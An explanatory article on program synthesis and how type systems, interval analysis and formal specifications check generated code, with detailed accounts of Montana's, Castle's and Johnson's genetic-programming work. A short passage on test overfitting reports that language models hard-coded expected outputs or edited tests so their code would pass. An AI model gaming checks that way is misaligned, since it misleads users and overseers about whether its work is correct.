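# Static analysis, type systems and formal specifications in automatic program generation

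## How programs are generated by search and how they are checked

Automatic program generation is the use of one program to write another from a description of what the new program should do, such as a set of examples, a logical formula or a request in English. Most methods treat the task as a search. A generator proposes a candidate program, and the system ranks the candidate against the goal and uses the ranking to guide the next proposal. The set of all programs the generator could produce is its search space. Since the 1990s, researchers have added checkers to this loop in evolutionary systems, exhaustive searches and language models. A checker judges a program by reasoning about its code instead of running it on sample inputs.

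Peleg (2025), in the lecture slides *Generating correct code for your programmers*, writes the task as ∃p ∈ L(G). ∀x. φ(p, x). That is, the task is to find a program p, in the language L(G) defined by the grammar G, such that the condition φ holds for p on every input x. This is difficult because the language contains far too many programs to try them all, and there are too many inputs to run a program on every one.

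### Three generators

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs. A run starts from a population of random programs, usually stored as trees. In the tree for `max(x + x, x + 3*y)`, the root is `max`, and the variables and the constant 3 are the leaves. The system runs every program and gives it a numerical score, called its fitness, based on how its behaviour compares with the desired behaviour. Fitter programs have a better chance of becoming parents. Recombination makes a child from randomly chosen parts of two parents, mutation alters a random part of one parent, and the children form the next generation. Poli explains in lecture slides that the available functions and variables define the search space, while the fitness measure specifies the goal.

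Random recombination produces many nonsensical programs, and the traditional defence is to make sure they run anyway. Poli's slides recommend that every function accept whatever any other function returns. For division, this means a "protected" version that returns a fixed value, commonly 1, when the divisor is 0. No candidate crashes, but some return a meaningless 1, which lowers their fitness only if a test triggers a division by 0.

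Systematic enumeration builds every program that a grammar allows, starting with the smallest, and tests each one. Testing one candidate on a few examples takes little computation, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program size, as *Narcissus* (2026) notes in presenting a faster search of this kind. For example, a toy language with the variables x and y, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication has 4 programs without any operation. Allowing up to one level of operations brings the total to 36, two levels to 2,596, and three levels to about 13.5 million.

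Peleg's slides show how a generator can limit the number of candidate programs. The target program must return 49 for x = 6, y = 8 and 29 for x = 4, y = 7. Working bottom-up, from small pieces to larger ones, the generator computes what each of the 32 one-step sums and products returns on the two examples. It keeps only one expression for each distinct pair of results. For example, `x + 0` gives the same results as `x`, and `y * x` the same as `x * y`. Only nine new expressions remain. At the next level, the generator finds `x * y + 1`, which fits both examples. *Bottom Up Explicit Search*, a set of lecture notes, traces this pruning by "observational equivalence" to Albarghouthi, Gulwani and Kincaid. Top-down search instead starts from an outline with holes, such as `? + ?`, and fills the holes one at a time. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, treats the choice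 between the two orders as important. The choice also affects checking, because a top-down generator works mostly with partial programs.

A language model writes from left to right in tokens, short fragments of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. After `return total /`, most of the probability might fall on `n`. *Dr. Boot* (2025) recounts that older synthesis systems mostly kept to small special-purpose languages because the search space of an ordinary programming language is enormous. Language models can handle ordinary languages because their probabilities concentrate on plausible code. But models typically output the most probable code, according to *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), and that code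 can be wrong. A system can search further by generating many programs for the same request and keeping the best, or by returning error messages to the model for another attempt.

Reinforcement learning moves the search into the model's training. The model writes many programs, an automatic judge gives each a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices behind high-reward programs more probable. The reward plays the role of fitness in genetic programming, which selects surviving programs for one problem and has no influence after the run. Because the reward changes the model itself, a trick that earned a high reward on one problem can reappear on the next.

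### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Consider a function that a generator might produce when the request is for an average:

```
int average(int total, int n) {
    return total / n;
}
```

If every test calls a function with n = 5, all the tests can pass even though the function crashes when n is 0. Two 32-bit integers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values, so any test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) note in *Static Program Analysis* that testing can reveal errors but cannot show their absence.

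Human programmers have long had this problem too, but they manage partly because a person who writes `total / n` is trying to compute an average. A search has only the test score to guide it. The program `total / 5` passes the same tests as `total / n`, so a search that ranks candidates by tests passed scores them equally. Peleg's two examples have the same defect. The expression `10*x - 11` also returns 49 and 29, but for x = 1, y = 1 it returns −1, where `x * y + 1` returns 2. Solar-Lezama gives the example factorial(6) = 720, which an enormous number of functions satisfy. The more candidates a search tries against a fixed set of tests, the more wrong programs it finds that pass them.

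*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) defines test overfitting as producing code that passes the tests a system can observe but fails hidden ones, and demonstrates it in language-model systems that repair reported software issues. Refining the code against the correct tests does not solve the problem, because the refinement can break other functions. *DevIntent* (2026) collects cruder cases from earlier studies, in which models hard-coded the expected outputs or edited the tests.

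Wrong code can also pass tests without being written to exploit them. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with model-written ones and re-ran each project's test suite. GPT-4o did best, with 124 passing suites. The study then inspected all 212 commits by hand, tracing the new code with the inputs that had triggered the original bugs, and concluded that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. Some of the wrong changes were empty patches, which pass when the test suite doesn't detect the original bug. The models in the study were well behind the strongest of 2026, so its counts are a poor guide to current systems, but a better model does not make the test suite more thorough.

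### The same function under three checkers

A type checker assigns each expression a type, such as integer or string, and applies a rule to every operation. The rule for division is that a number divided by a number is a number. Both `total` and `n` are integers, so `average` passes. The checker would have rejected `total / "five"`, even in a branch that no test reaches, but it does not check whether a divisor is zero. *Type Safety*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of 3 divided by 0, which is well-typed but has no value. A language designer could require proof that every divisor is nonzero, but most choose a run-time check because the stricter rule tends to exclude too many good programs.

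Interval analysis is a form of static analysis that runs the program on ranges instead of values. Each variable holds a lower and an upper bound, and each operation works on these bounds, so if n lies in [0, 1000], n + 1 lies in [1, 1001]. A condition such as `n > 0` narrows the range inside its branch, and where two branches meet, the analysis takes the smallest range that covers both. Nothing in `average` limits n, so its range includes 0, and the analysis flags the division.

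Loops need more care because a naive analysis would repeat the loop as many times as the program does. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, analyzes a loop that counts X up from 0 while X is below 40. The analysis replaces any bound that keeps growing with infinity, which gives X a safe but imprecise range of [0, +∞] at the head of the loop. A second pass narrows the range to [0, 40], which implies that X equals 40 when the loop ends. The first pass takes eight steps, and would take the same number if the limit were a million.

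A verifier needs a formal specification, a machine-readable statement of what the program must do. For `average`, the precondition, which every caller must guarantee, could be total ≥ 0 and n > 0. The postcondition, which the function must guarantee, could be result × n ≤ total < (result + 1) × n. The verifier tries to prove that, for every input the precondition allows, the division is safe and the postcondition holds. `total / n` now passes. `total / 5` fails, because for total = 10 and n = 2 it returns 2, and 10 is not below 3 × 2. Interval analysis accepts `total / 5` because here it checks only that the divisor is never 0. The verifier's result is only as good as the specification, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes from its experiments that writing a correct one still takes a human.

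### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

A checker is sound for a property if every program it accepts has that property. It is complete for the property if it accepts every program that has it. A type checker can be sound for "never adds a number to a string" without ruling out division by zero. A test suite used only to check for division by zero is unsound, because it accepted `average`, which can divide by zero. It is complete, because a program that never divides by zero cannot fail that check.

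Interval analysis, by contrast, can reject a safe program. For example, `total / (n*n + 1)` is safe for any n in [−10, 10], because a square is never negative and the divisor is therefore at least 1. Naive interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated, even though both are the same n, so it multiplies [−10, 10] by [−10, 10] and gets [−100, 100]. Adding 1 gives [−99, 101], which contains 0, so the analysis raises a false alarm and rejects the program.

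A special rule for squares fixes this case by placing n × n in [0, 100] and the divisor in [1, 101]. The rule is not enough for the divisor n*n + n + 1, which is never below 1 for whole numbers n. The analysis computes [0, 100] + [−10, 10] + 1 = [−9, 111] and raises the alarm again. Adding a guard to `average` that handles n = 0 separately may not remove the alarm either. Miné gives an example in which x lies in [−10, 10], one branch handles x = 0, and the other divides x by its absolute value. The alarm remains because no single interval can express "−10 to 10 except 0". Miné removes it with a second analysis that runs backwards from the supposed division by zero and finds that no execution leads there. More precise analyses exist at every level, but they take more time.

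Under Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer for all programs. For example, adding the line `1 / 0` to the end of a program whose own divisions are safe produces a program that divides by zero exactly when the original one finishes. A perfect checker for division by zero could therefore also decide which programs finish, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

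A tool that must always finish, unaided, on arbitrary programs will therefore either accept some incorrect programs or reject some correct ones. Miné, following Cousot and Cousot, classifies the main checking methods by what they give up. Deductive verification is precise and applies to a wide range of programs, but people must guide the proofs. Model checking, which explores all the states that a system can reach, is limited to finite or otherwise manageable systems. Static analysis runs automatically on ordinary programs but can raise false alarms.

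### Where a checker joins the search

A generator can use a checker as a constraint that rules candidates out, or as a score that contributes to fitness or reward. The checker's imperfections have different effects in each role. An incomplete checker used as a constraint removes correct programs from the search space. If it wrongly rejects `total / (n*n + 1)` and the only short solution contains that expression, the search cannot find that solution. When the checker is used as a score, the same false alarm only lowers the program's rank, and good test results can make up for it.

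Most checkers only accept or reject a program, but a search needs a score that distinguishes nearly correct programs from those that are far from correct. If a verifier rejects all thousand programs in a population, they have equal fitness and selection has no basis for choosing among them. Designers then have to derive a finer score from the checker, such as the number of warnings or of conditions proved. The search then optimizes this score, so it can favor programs that produce fewer warnings because they do less.

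A checker can act earliest while the generator is building the program, by limiting the next step. Peleg's slides add typing rules to the toy grammar so that an enumerator never constructs `len(2)`, the length of a number. Similarly, a system that uses a language model can block tokens that cannot lead to an acceptable program. These checks have to be fast because they run at every step.

A checker can also examine a partial program and discard it if no way of filling its holes could produce a correct program. Suppose the program must turn the list [1, 2, 3] into [4, 5], and the generator has reached `map(list, ?)`, which applies some unknown function to each element. Mapping never changes the length of a list, so no function in the hole can give the right output, and the generator can skip every completion. A sound check of a partial program must never discard one that has a correct completion,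 whereas a sound check of a finished program must never accept an incorrect one.

A finished program can be checked most thoroughly, including by a full proof against a specification. Finding a fault at this stage also wastes the most computation, because the generator has already produced the whole candidate and rejecting it rules out only that one program.

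## Types in genetic programming: Montana's strongly typed trees

The type checker caught the least of the three checkers applied to `average`, but it is fast enough to run at every step of building a program. In the early 1990s David Montana, at Bolt Beranek and Newman, built type rules into genetic programming so that no population would contain an ill-typed program.

### Koza's trees and the closure requirement

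John Koza, who gave genetic programming its name and standard form, evolved programs in Lisp, a language whose nested expressions form trees. Subtree crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and swaps the subtrees rooted at those nodes. Castle (2012), in *Evolving High-Level Imperative Program Trees with Genetic Programming*, illustrates this with the parents (2 + x) * (3 − x) and (2 − 1) + (x + x). Swapping the first x in the first parent with the x + x in the second gives the children (2 + (x + x)) * (3 − x) and (2 − 1) + x.

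Any swap between these parents gives a program that runs, because every part of both returns a number. This fails once the functions include a comparison such as `gt(x, y)`, which is true when x is greater than y. Crossover will eventually put the comparison inside an addition, and the computer will have to add a truth value to a number. Koza avoided this by requiring closure, the same rule behind protected division, which means every function must accept any value it is given. A comparison then returns +1 or −1 instead of true or false.

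The designer has to define a result for every possible type mismatch, which is easy for truth values but hard for the sum of a list and a matrix. The search also has to handle the programs this allows. Under these conventions, for example, `plus(gt(x, x), x)` is legal and computes x − 1, because `gt(x, x)` is always false and false counts as −1.

### How many trees are well typed

A small language shows how common such mixtures are. Its terminals, the leaves of a tree, are the number x and the boolean (true-or-false) value b. Its functions are `plus`, which adds two numbers, `gt`, which compares two numbers and returns a boolean, and `if`, which takes a boolean and two numbers and returns one of the numbers. A tree's depth is the number of functions on its longest path, so x alone has depth 0.

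If any tree can fill any argument, the trees up to depth 1 are the 2 terminals, 2 × 2 = 4 uses of `plus`, 4 of `gt` and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of `if`, making 18. Only five are well typed, namely x, b, `plus(x, x)`, `gt(x, x)` and `if(b, x, x)`. Up to depth 2, each argument can be any of the 18 trees, which gives 2 + 18² + 18² + 18³ = 6,482 trees. Three of the five well-typed trees return numbers and two return booleans, so up to depth 2 there are 1 + 3² + 2 × 3² = 28 well-typed trees that return a number and 1 + 3² = 10 that return a boolean.

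| Maximum depth | All trees | Well-typed trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 6,482 | 38 |
| 3 | about 272 billion | 9,410 |

At depth 3, only about one tree in 29 million is well typed. A system that built trees without checking types and then discarded the ill-typed ones would discard almost all of them, so the type rules have to be applied during construction.

Many of the remaining trees are redundant. The 38 well-typed trees up to depth 2 compute only 10 different functions, because `if(b, x, x)` is the same as `x` and `gt(x, x)` is always false. The type rules also exclude some harmless trees, such as `if(gt(x, x), plus(b, x), x)`, which never evaluates its faulty addition. Excluding this tree loses nothing, since `x` alone computes the same function.

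### Growing and recombining typed trees

*Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (Montana, 1993) replaces the closure requirement with type declarations. Each terminal has a type, and each function declares a type for every argument and for its result. The root of a tree must return the type the problem requires, and every other node must return the type its parent declares for that argument.

Growing such a tree from the root down can lead to a dead end. Suppose the small language has no terminal b, and the generator needs a number and has room for one function with terminals beneath it. It could choose `if`, which returns a number, but `if` also needs a boolean argument, and the only terminal left is the number x.

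Montana avoids this with a table computed before the run, which Castle describes in detail. The first row holds the types that terminals can supply, here only number. The second row holds the types that functions can return when their arguments come from the first row. `plus` contributes number and `gt` contributes boolean, while `if` is unavailable because the first row has no boolean. The second row has both types, so all three functions are available from the third row on. At each node, the generator chooses only functions whose arguments the row below can supply, so it can always finish the tree. If some branches may stop early, the generator needs a separate table with the terminal types added to every row. Type-constrained decoding for language models must also avoid prefixes that it can't complete.

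Montana's crossover picks the first node at random, as Koza's does, but picks the second only from nodes of the same type. For example, `if(gt(x, x), plus(x, x), x)` and `plus(x, if(b, x, x))` contain one boolean subtree each. Swapping those gives `if(b, plus(x, x), x)` and `plus(x, if(gt(x, x), x, x))`, which are both well typed. Mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly grown one of the same type.

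As declared above, `if` can choose only between numbers. Choosing between booleans or between lists would take a separate function for each type. A revised report under the same title, by Montana (1994), added generic functions, which have a type variable in their declaration. A generic `if` takes a boolean and two values of any type T, and returns a T. To fill the table, the system tries each generic function on every combination of types from the row below. When several combinations give the same return type, the generator picks one at random. For example, a generic `gt` returns a boolean whether it compares numbers or letters.

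With generic functions, types can also express more than grammars can. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) points out that restricting a search with plain types is equivalent to using a grammar with the types as its symbols. In the grammar for the small language, a number is x, `plus(number, number)` or `if(boolean, number, number)`, and a boolean is b or `gt(number, number)`. The result type of a generic function depends on its argument types, so a grammar of this kind would need a separate copy of the rule for each type, and there are infinitely many types because lists can be nested to any depth.

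Montana's 1995 journal paper applied the system to four problems: least-squares regression with matrices, the Kalman filter (which estimates the state of a changing system from noisy measurements), a function that returns the nth element of a list, and one that applies a given function to every element. The standard least-squares solution is (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb for a matrix A and a vector b. Closure was inadequate for this problem because most ways of combining matrices and vectors of different sizes have no meaning. But types cannot guarantee that AᵀA has an inverse, because that depends on the numbers in A. The 1994 version therefore leaves matrix inversion unprotected and traps the error when the program runs.

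### Rules other than types

Janikow (1996) observes in *A methodology for processing problem constraints in genetic programming* that many searches explore redundant or invalid solutions. In the proposed method, the user states which functions and terminals may fill each argument of each function. The system converts these rules into lists of legal choices, which it consults when it creates or alters a tree.

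Such rules can exclude combinations that types permit. If the small language had a function `not`, a type checker would accept `not(not(b))`, because `not` takes and returns a boolean. A Janikow rule can forbid `not` directly inside `not` without losing anything, because `b` gives the same result. But the user has to know which combinations are useless, and a mistaken rule can remove the solution. Aleshunas (2013), a doctoral thesis supervised by Janikow, studies an adaptable version that learns from good programs which combinations to favour.

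More expressive rules also take longer to process, as *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (2022) notes of attribute grammars, which attach extra information to the symbols of an ordinary grammar.

### What typing costs the search

Crossover allows fewer swaps in a typed population. The two parents in the earlier example have 8 and 6 nodes, so Koza's crossover can choose from 48 pairs, while Montana's can choose from 35 pairs of number nodes and one pair of boolean nodes. If the second parent is `plus(x, x)`, a boolean node chosen in the first parent has no match there. In that case, Montana advises returning either the parents unchanged or nothing. The share of matching pairs falls as the number of types grows. If ten types were equally common, only about one pair in ten would match.

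A rare type can also reduce diversity. Crossover only moves existing subtrees around, so if few boolean subtrees survive selection, the population keeps reusing them until mutation makes new ones, and much of Koza's own work used no mutation. Even when mutation is used, it may not help. Castle warns that when the rules leave little choice at a node, the new subtree can be identical to the old one, and the search then evaluates the same program twice.

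Types can also exclude the solution from the search space. No well-typed tree in the small language computes x − 1, because every tree that returns a number returns a positive whole multiple of x. Under closure, `plus(gt(x, x), x)` computes it at depth 2. A designer can make x − 1 expressible by adding the constant −1, but every new terminal enlarges the search space again.

Types therefore help if they remove wrong programs faster than right ones. *Strongly typed genetic programming in evolving cooperation strategies* (Haynes, Wainwright and colleagues, 1995) compared typed and untyped genetic programming on the task of evolving strategies for several predators chasing one prey on a grid. The typed programs performed significantly better and were easier to understand. They caught the prey without explicitly sensing where the other predators were or communicating with them. This is good evidence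 for types, though it comes from a single task. Success on matrix problems is weaker evidence that types speed up the search, because an untyped search can hardly express those problems.

### Castle's structural constraints

Ordinary languages such as Java also have rules that data types don't cover. The left side of an assignment, for example, must be a variable. Montana's types can require both sides to be integers, but they would still allow x + 1 on the left. Castle therefore also specified what kind of node may fill each argument. An assignment takes a variable and an expression. A loop takes a variable for its counter, an expression for the number of repetitions and a block of statements for its body. Every program has the same outline of three statements followed by a variable to return. To avoid infinite loops, Castle capped each counting loop at 100 repetitions.

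Montana's table becomes unwieldy when each argument has two requirements, so Castle's generator backtracks instead. When no node fits, it abandons the partial subtree and tries another.

Castle tested the system on six problems: factorial, Fibonacci, list reversal, list sorting, parity and triangle. The parity problem is to decide whether a list of booleans of any length contains an even number of trues, and the triangle problem is to print a triangle of asterisks of a given height. Each problem had 500 runs, each with a population of 500 and up to 50 generations. Castle then repeated the experiment with data types only, as in Montana's basic system. The success rates below count runs that found a program correct on both the training cases and separate test cases. The effort is the number of programs a search must process to have a 99% chance of finding a solution.

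| Problem | Success, types only | Success, types and structure | Effort, types only | Effort, types and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | 11.2% | 72.0% | 383,000 | 25,700 |
| Fibonacci | 6.0% | 56.2% | 1,360,000 | 40,500 |
| Parity | 9.0% | 80.0% | 691,000 | 29,500 |
| Reverse list | 99.6% | 77.0% | 11,100 | 29,200 |
| Sort list | 55.0% | 71.2% | 115,000 | 65,200 |
| Triangles | 31.2% | 69.6% | 120,000 | 15,900 |

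Structure helped on five problems, most of all on Fibonacci, where the effort fell by a factor of more than 30. Castle attributes this to the fixed outline, which forces each program to contain some real logic. With types alone, the populations contained many programs too simple to use the loops. The list problems benefited less because their types already impose almost the same outline. Only two nodes in those languages can return a list: the input, which earns a poor score, and a complete subroutine. On list reversal, the extra rules made the search worse.

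Castle acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The version with types only might do better with other functions or settings. Both versions use types, so the experiment measures the value of adding structure to them and doesn't compare either with closure.

Another of Castle's experiments varied the number of statements in a block, which changes the size of the search space but not the types. With blocks of two, three and four statements, list reversal succeeded in 93.2%, 77.0% and 48.6% of runs. Fibonacci succeeded in 43.0%, 56.2% and 52.8%, doing best with three statements. A smaller space was easier to search until the blocks became too short for a convenient solution.

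Many programs that the rules allowed were still wrong. On parity, 20.2% of runs that used only types solved the training cases, but fewer than half of those solutions worked on longer lists. The training cases were the eight possible lists of three booleans, which a nested logical expression can handle without a loop. List reversal had a similar problem. Three swaps are enough to reverse a list of seven, so a block of three statements could pass on short lists without a loop. Castle trained on lists of nine and ten elements to prevent this.

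Types also don't make the fitness score more informative. For example, a program that loops over a whole list, swapping each element with its mirror image, swaps every pair twice and returns the list in its original order. It gets a very poor score even though one small mutation would turn it into a correct reversal.

Castle then let programs declare their own variables, which made crossover harder again. A subtree that uses a variable can move into a program that never declares it, so the system has to repair the child. Whether the declarations improved the success rate depended on the problem. In 2008, four years before Castle's thesis, Gal Katz and Doron Peled used a model checker to assign fitness to typed trees.

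### Software metrics as a guide

Besides ruling programs out, Castle looked for a measurement of the code that was quick to compute and could guide the search. Software engineers use metrics such as cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple program is the number of decision points plus one, to find code that is likely to be faulty or hard to maintain. Like static analysis, computing such a metric doesn't require running the program. If a metric predicted a program's fitness or running time, the search could concentrate on regions likely to contain fit or fast programs.

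Castle calculated seven metrics for every program from 500 runs on each of the six problems. Besides cyclomatic complexity, they included the number of nodes, the depth, the number of statements and Halstead's effort, a formula based on counts of operators and operands. The correlations with fitness ran from −0.18 to +0.24, so even the strongest accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Larger programs had slightly lower error on five problems but slightly higher error on triangles.

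Castle concluded that the metrics were poorly suited to improving the search. They mostly tracked program size and were designed for human code. Evolved programs contain statements that do nothing, such as the `i = i` in one of Castle's correct factorial programs, and these inflate the metrics. The parity programs had an average cyclomatic complexity of 32.5, against a recommended maximum of 10, largely because of deeply nested logical expressions.

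These results are correlations, and Castle did not run a search that rewarded low complexity. Earlier studies that Castle cites included program size in the fitness measure, which made programs smaller but sometimes less able to solve the problem.

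## Interval analysis as part of the fitness: a robot that must not hit a barrier

Interval analysis computes bounds on the values a program can produce, which are closer to the program's task than Castle's software metrics were. Colin Johnson included such bounds in the fitness of an evolving robot controller in *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints*, published in December 2002, ten years before Castle's thesis. Johnson wanted a formal guarantee because evolved code is often too obscure for a person to verify afterwards.

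### The task and the programs

The robot is a point in a simulated square 200 units wide. It must stay as close as possible to a second robot, the target, which moves one unit per step in random directions. It must also stay to the right of a barrier, a vertical line that moves by up to 5 units per step. The robot starts at (120, 100) and the target at (100, 100). Johnson gives the barrier's starting position as y = 100, presumably a slip for x = 100, since the line runs parallel to the y-axis. The two goals conflict whenever the target moves to the left of the barrier.

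A simulation lasts 1,000 steps. In each step, the robot reads eight sensors that detect the target and one that measures the distance to the barrier, then runs the program once. The program has 20 statements, each of which increases or decreases x or y. A statement may depend on one condition, on either a sensor or the distance to the barrier. There are no loops or nested conditions, so one pass is enough to analyze the program.

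The population holds 50 programs. Crossover builds a child by taking each statement from one parent or the other, and mutation changes a statement's arithmetic or its condition. Every statement is valid on its own, so any combination of statements from two parents runs, and the system does not need Montana's type rules.

### The analysis, line by line

The analysis tracks the smallest and largest total change in x that the program could make in one step. Johnson gives this example, here with the interval after each statement:

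```
                              // (0, 0)
x++;                          // (1, 1)
if (sensor[3] is active) {
    x++;
}                             // (1, 2)
```

The robot has not moved before the first statement, so both bounds are 0. The unconditional `x++` raises both to 1. After the conditional statement, the total is 2 if the sensor is active and 1 if it is not, so the interval is [1, 2]. Because the interval covers both cases, the result holds for any sensor readings, including combinations that never occur in the simulations.

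In programs this simple, an unconditional `x++` raises the lower bound by 1, a conditional `x++` leaves it unchanged, and an `x--` lowers it by 1 whether or not it is conditional.

The barrier moves at most 5 units a step, so a robot beside it is safe if the lower bound is greater than 5. But a program that moved right by 6 on every step would reach the edge of the square within 14 steps and could not follow anything. Johnson therefore ran two analyses, one for when the robot is close enough to the barrier that it might be hit unless it moves right on the next turn, and one for when it is anywhere else.

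The two results can differ because some statements depend on the distance to the barrier. Suppose a program contains seven copies of "if the barrier is close, `x++`" and one of "if sensor 3 is active, `x--`". Near the barrier, the interval reaches (7, 7) and then widens to (6, 7), which passes. Elsewhere it is (−1, 0), so the robot can still move left after the target. With only six copies of the first statement, the interval near the barrier would be (5, 6), which fails because the lower bound must be greater than 5.

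The guarantee also depends on where "close" begins. A robot 8 units from the barrier that moves 4 units left while the barrier moves 5 units right ends up on the wrong side of it. The close zone must therefore extend at least 5 units farther than the robot's largest leftward move. The robot also needs room to its right, and Johnson's paper does not discuss a robot pinned between the barrier and the edge of the square.

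### Combining the proof with the performance

The raw fitness comes from simulation. On each step, a robot at distance d from the target earns 50 − d points, or nothing if d exceeds 50. These points are summed over 1,000 steps and 50 training cases, for a maximum of 2.5 million. Johnson multiplied the raw fitness by a factor that depends on the lower bound near the barrier.

| Guaranteed movement to the right, near the barrier | Multiplier | Can be reported as a solution |
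|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 3 | Yes |
| From 0 to 5 | 1.8 | No |
| Less than 0 | 1 | No |

The middle row gives evolution an intermediate step. Without it, a program that always moved at least 4 units away from the barrier would earn no more than one that might drive straight into it. The scale is still coarse, because a mutation that raises the guarantee from 1 to 4, or from −10 to −1, earns no extra reward.

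Johnson used roulette-wheel selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. A program that passes the analysis with a raw fitness of 400,000 scores 1,200,000, so it becomes a parent more often than an unsafe program with a raw fitness of 1,000,000. An unsafe program with 1,300,000 would still be selected more often than either. Because Johnson multiplied the two parts of the fitness instead of adding them, a program that simply ran to the right would score very little, even though it would earn the full factor of 3 for safety, because its raw fitness would be tiny.

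Two stricter rules supplement this soft preference. The system reports a program as a solution only if it passes. It also copies the fittest passing program unchanged into each new generation, even if an unsafe program has a higher score. If no program passes, it copies the fittest overall. Once a passing program has appeared, the population therefore always contains at least one.

The search uses interval analysis to score candidate programs, and it returns only programs that pass the analysis. Unsafe programs stay in the population, where crossover can reuse their statements. Some later enumerative systems instead use intervals to discard partial programs.

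Interval analysis also takes much less computation than simulation. Scoring one program by simulation takes 50,000 runs of 20 statements, or a million statements executed, while the two interval analyses together process 40 statements.

### What six runs found

Johnson ran the system six times and plotted the results over 100 generations. The number of programs that passed the analysis rose until almost all the programs in the search were passing. The best passing program had a raw fitness of 1,195,559, which was 31% higher than the 910,091 scored by a basic program that Johnson wrote by hand. These scores average about 23.9 and 18.2 points per step, out of a possible 50. If neither robot ever fell more than 50 units behind, their average distances to the target were about 26 and 32 units respectively.

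These runs show that the method can work, since the search found programs that follow the target and also have a proof about the barrier. They are poor evidence that the analysis improved the search, because Johnson reports no runs without the multipliers and none that penalized collisions in the simulation instead. The share of passing programs grew, as one would expect when passing triples a program's fitness and the best passing program always survives. The comparison with the hand-written program is also lopsided, because it sets one basic program against the best of up to 30,000 evolved ones, scored on the cases that guided their evolution.

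The proof doesn't depend on the number of runs. If the analysis is sound and the barrier keeps to its speed limit, a program that passes is safe near the barrier however the barrier moves. The other half of the score is based on 50 training cases and gives no such guarantee.

### A safe program that the analysis rejects

Consider an invented program in which s stands for "sensor 3 is active":

```
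if (s)      x += 6;      // (0, 6)
if (not s)  x += 6;      // (0, 12)
```

The robot reads its sensors once per step, so exactly one of these conditions is true and the robot always moves 6 units to the right, which is enough to escape the barrier. After the first statement the analysis gives (0, 6), because the move may or may not happen. The second statement may again add 0 or 6, so the interval becomes (0, 12). The lower bound of 0 would require s to be false at the first statement and true at the second.

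The analysis makes this mistake because it merges the two branches after each condition. Before the merge, 6 belonged to the case where s is true and 0 to the case where it is false. The interval (0, 6) keeps both numbers but drops the link to s, so at the next statement the analysis has to allow for every combination. Replacing each statement with six copies that use steps of 1 still fits within the 20-statement limit, but also gives (0, 12).

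The program therefore earns a factor of 1.8 instead of 3. Suppose it competes with a program that behaves identically but contains a single `x += 6`, and both have a raw fitness of 600,000. Their scores are 1,080,000 and 1,800,000, so the simpler program becomes a parent five times for every three times the other does. If nothing else influenced selection, after five generations there would be about 13 copies of the simpler program for each copy of the other. The rejected program would need a raw fitness 67% higher to match the simpler program's score. Even then, the system would not report it or protect it from one generation to the next.

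Little is lost here, since the simpler program does the same job. But selection also acts against safe programs whose conditions serve a purpose. A program that moves 6 units when s is true and 8 when it is false is also safe, but the analysis gives it (0, 14). Rewritten as an unconditional move of 6 followed by "if not s, `x += 2`", it gets (6, 8) and passes. Selection thus favors safe programs written in a form that makes their safety easy to prove. The false rejection only slows the search if mutation and crossover can reach such a form, but otherwise the search may miss the solution.

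A more precise analysis would treat the two values of s separately and get (6, 6) each time. Such splitting can take too much computation in general, because 20 independent conditions have about a million combinations. In Johnson's task, however, the target sensors have at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations if each is either active or inactive. Repeating both analyses for all 256 would take about 10,000 statement evaluations per program, or 1% of the computation used by the simulations.

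### Fitness from analysis alone

Before the robot experiment, Huelsbergen (2000) evolved sorting programs without concrete test data in *Abstract program evaluation and its application to sorter evolution*. The programs ran on abstract inputs, each of which stands for many concrete ones, using operators that compute on abstract values instead of integers or real numbers. This method needs far fewer tests, which makes the fitness faster to compute, and a program that passes all of them is correct for every possible input.

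Sorting three numbers illustrates the principle. Three 32-bit integers have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of values, but there are only 13 ways to order three numbers, counting ties. A program that only compares and moves its inputs behaves the same way on all inputs with the same order, so 13 abstract tests cover every input. The order decides every comparison, so no branches have to merge, and a correct program of this kind always passes. The number of tests passed also gives a finer score than Johnson's three levels.

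The approach fails when the program does more than compare numbers. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 4 are in the same order, but the sum of the first two numbers is less than the third in one case and greater in the other. An abstract input that records only the order is not enough to determine which. The number of orders also grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten different numbers.

Johnson had proposed the general idea of measuring fitness by static analysis in April 2002, eight months before the robot paper, in *Deriving genetic programming fitness properties by static analysis*. Johnson claimed the same main advantage as Huelsbergen, that one can formally trust a solution on all inputs. The test example was a geometric placement problem, in which the analysis judged the whole task. This is possible when a precise condition describes everything the program should do. It would not have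 worked for the robot, because measuring how closely a program follows a randomly moving target takes many simulations.

Johnson (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking*, generalizes this point with an idea from Partridge and colleagues. Some problems, such as pattern recognition, are naturally defined by examples, and forcing them into a formal specification creates a "specification bottleneck". Genetic programming often creates the reverse, which Johnson calls a "data bottleneck", by using a handful of tests to score a problem that has a clear specification. On this view, each part of a task should contribute to fitness in its own form, so the robot's barrier would be expressed as a specification and its target-following as data.

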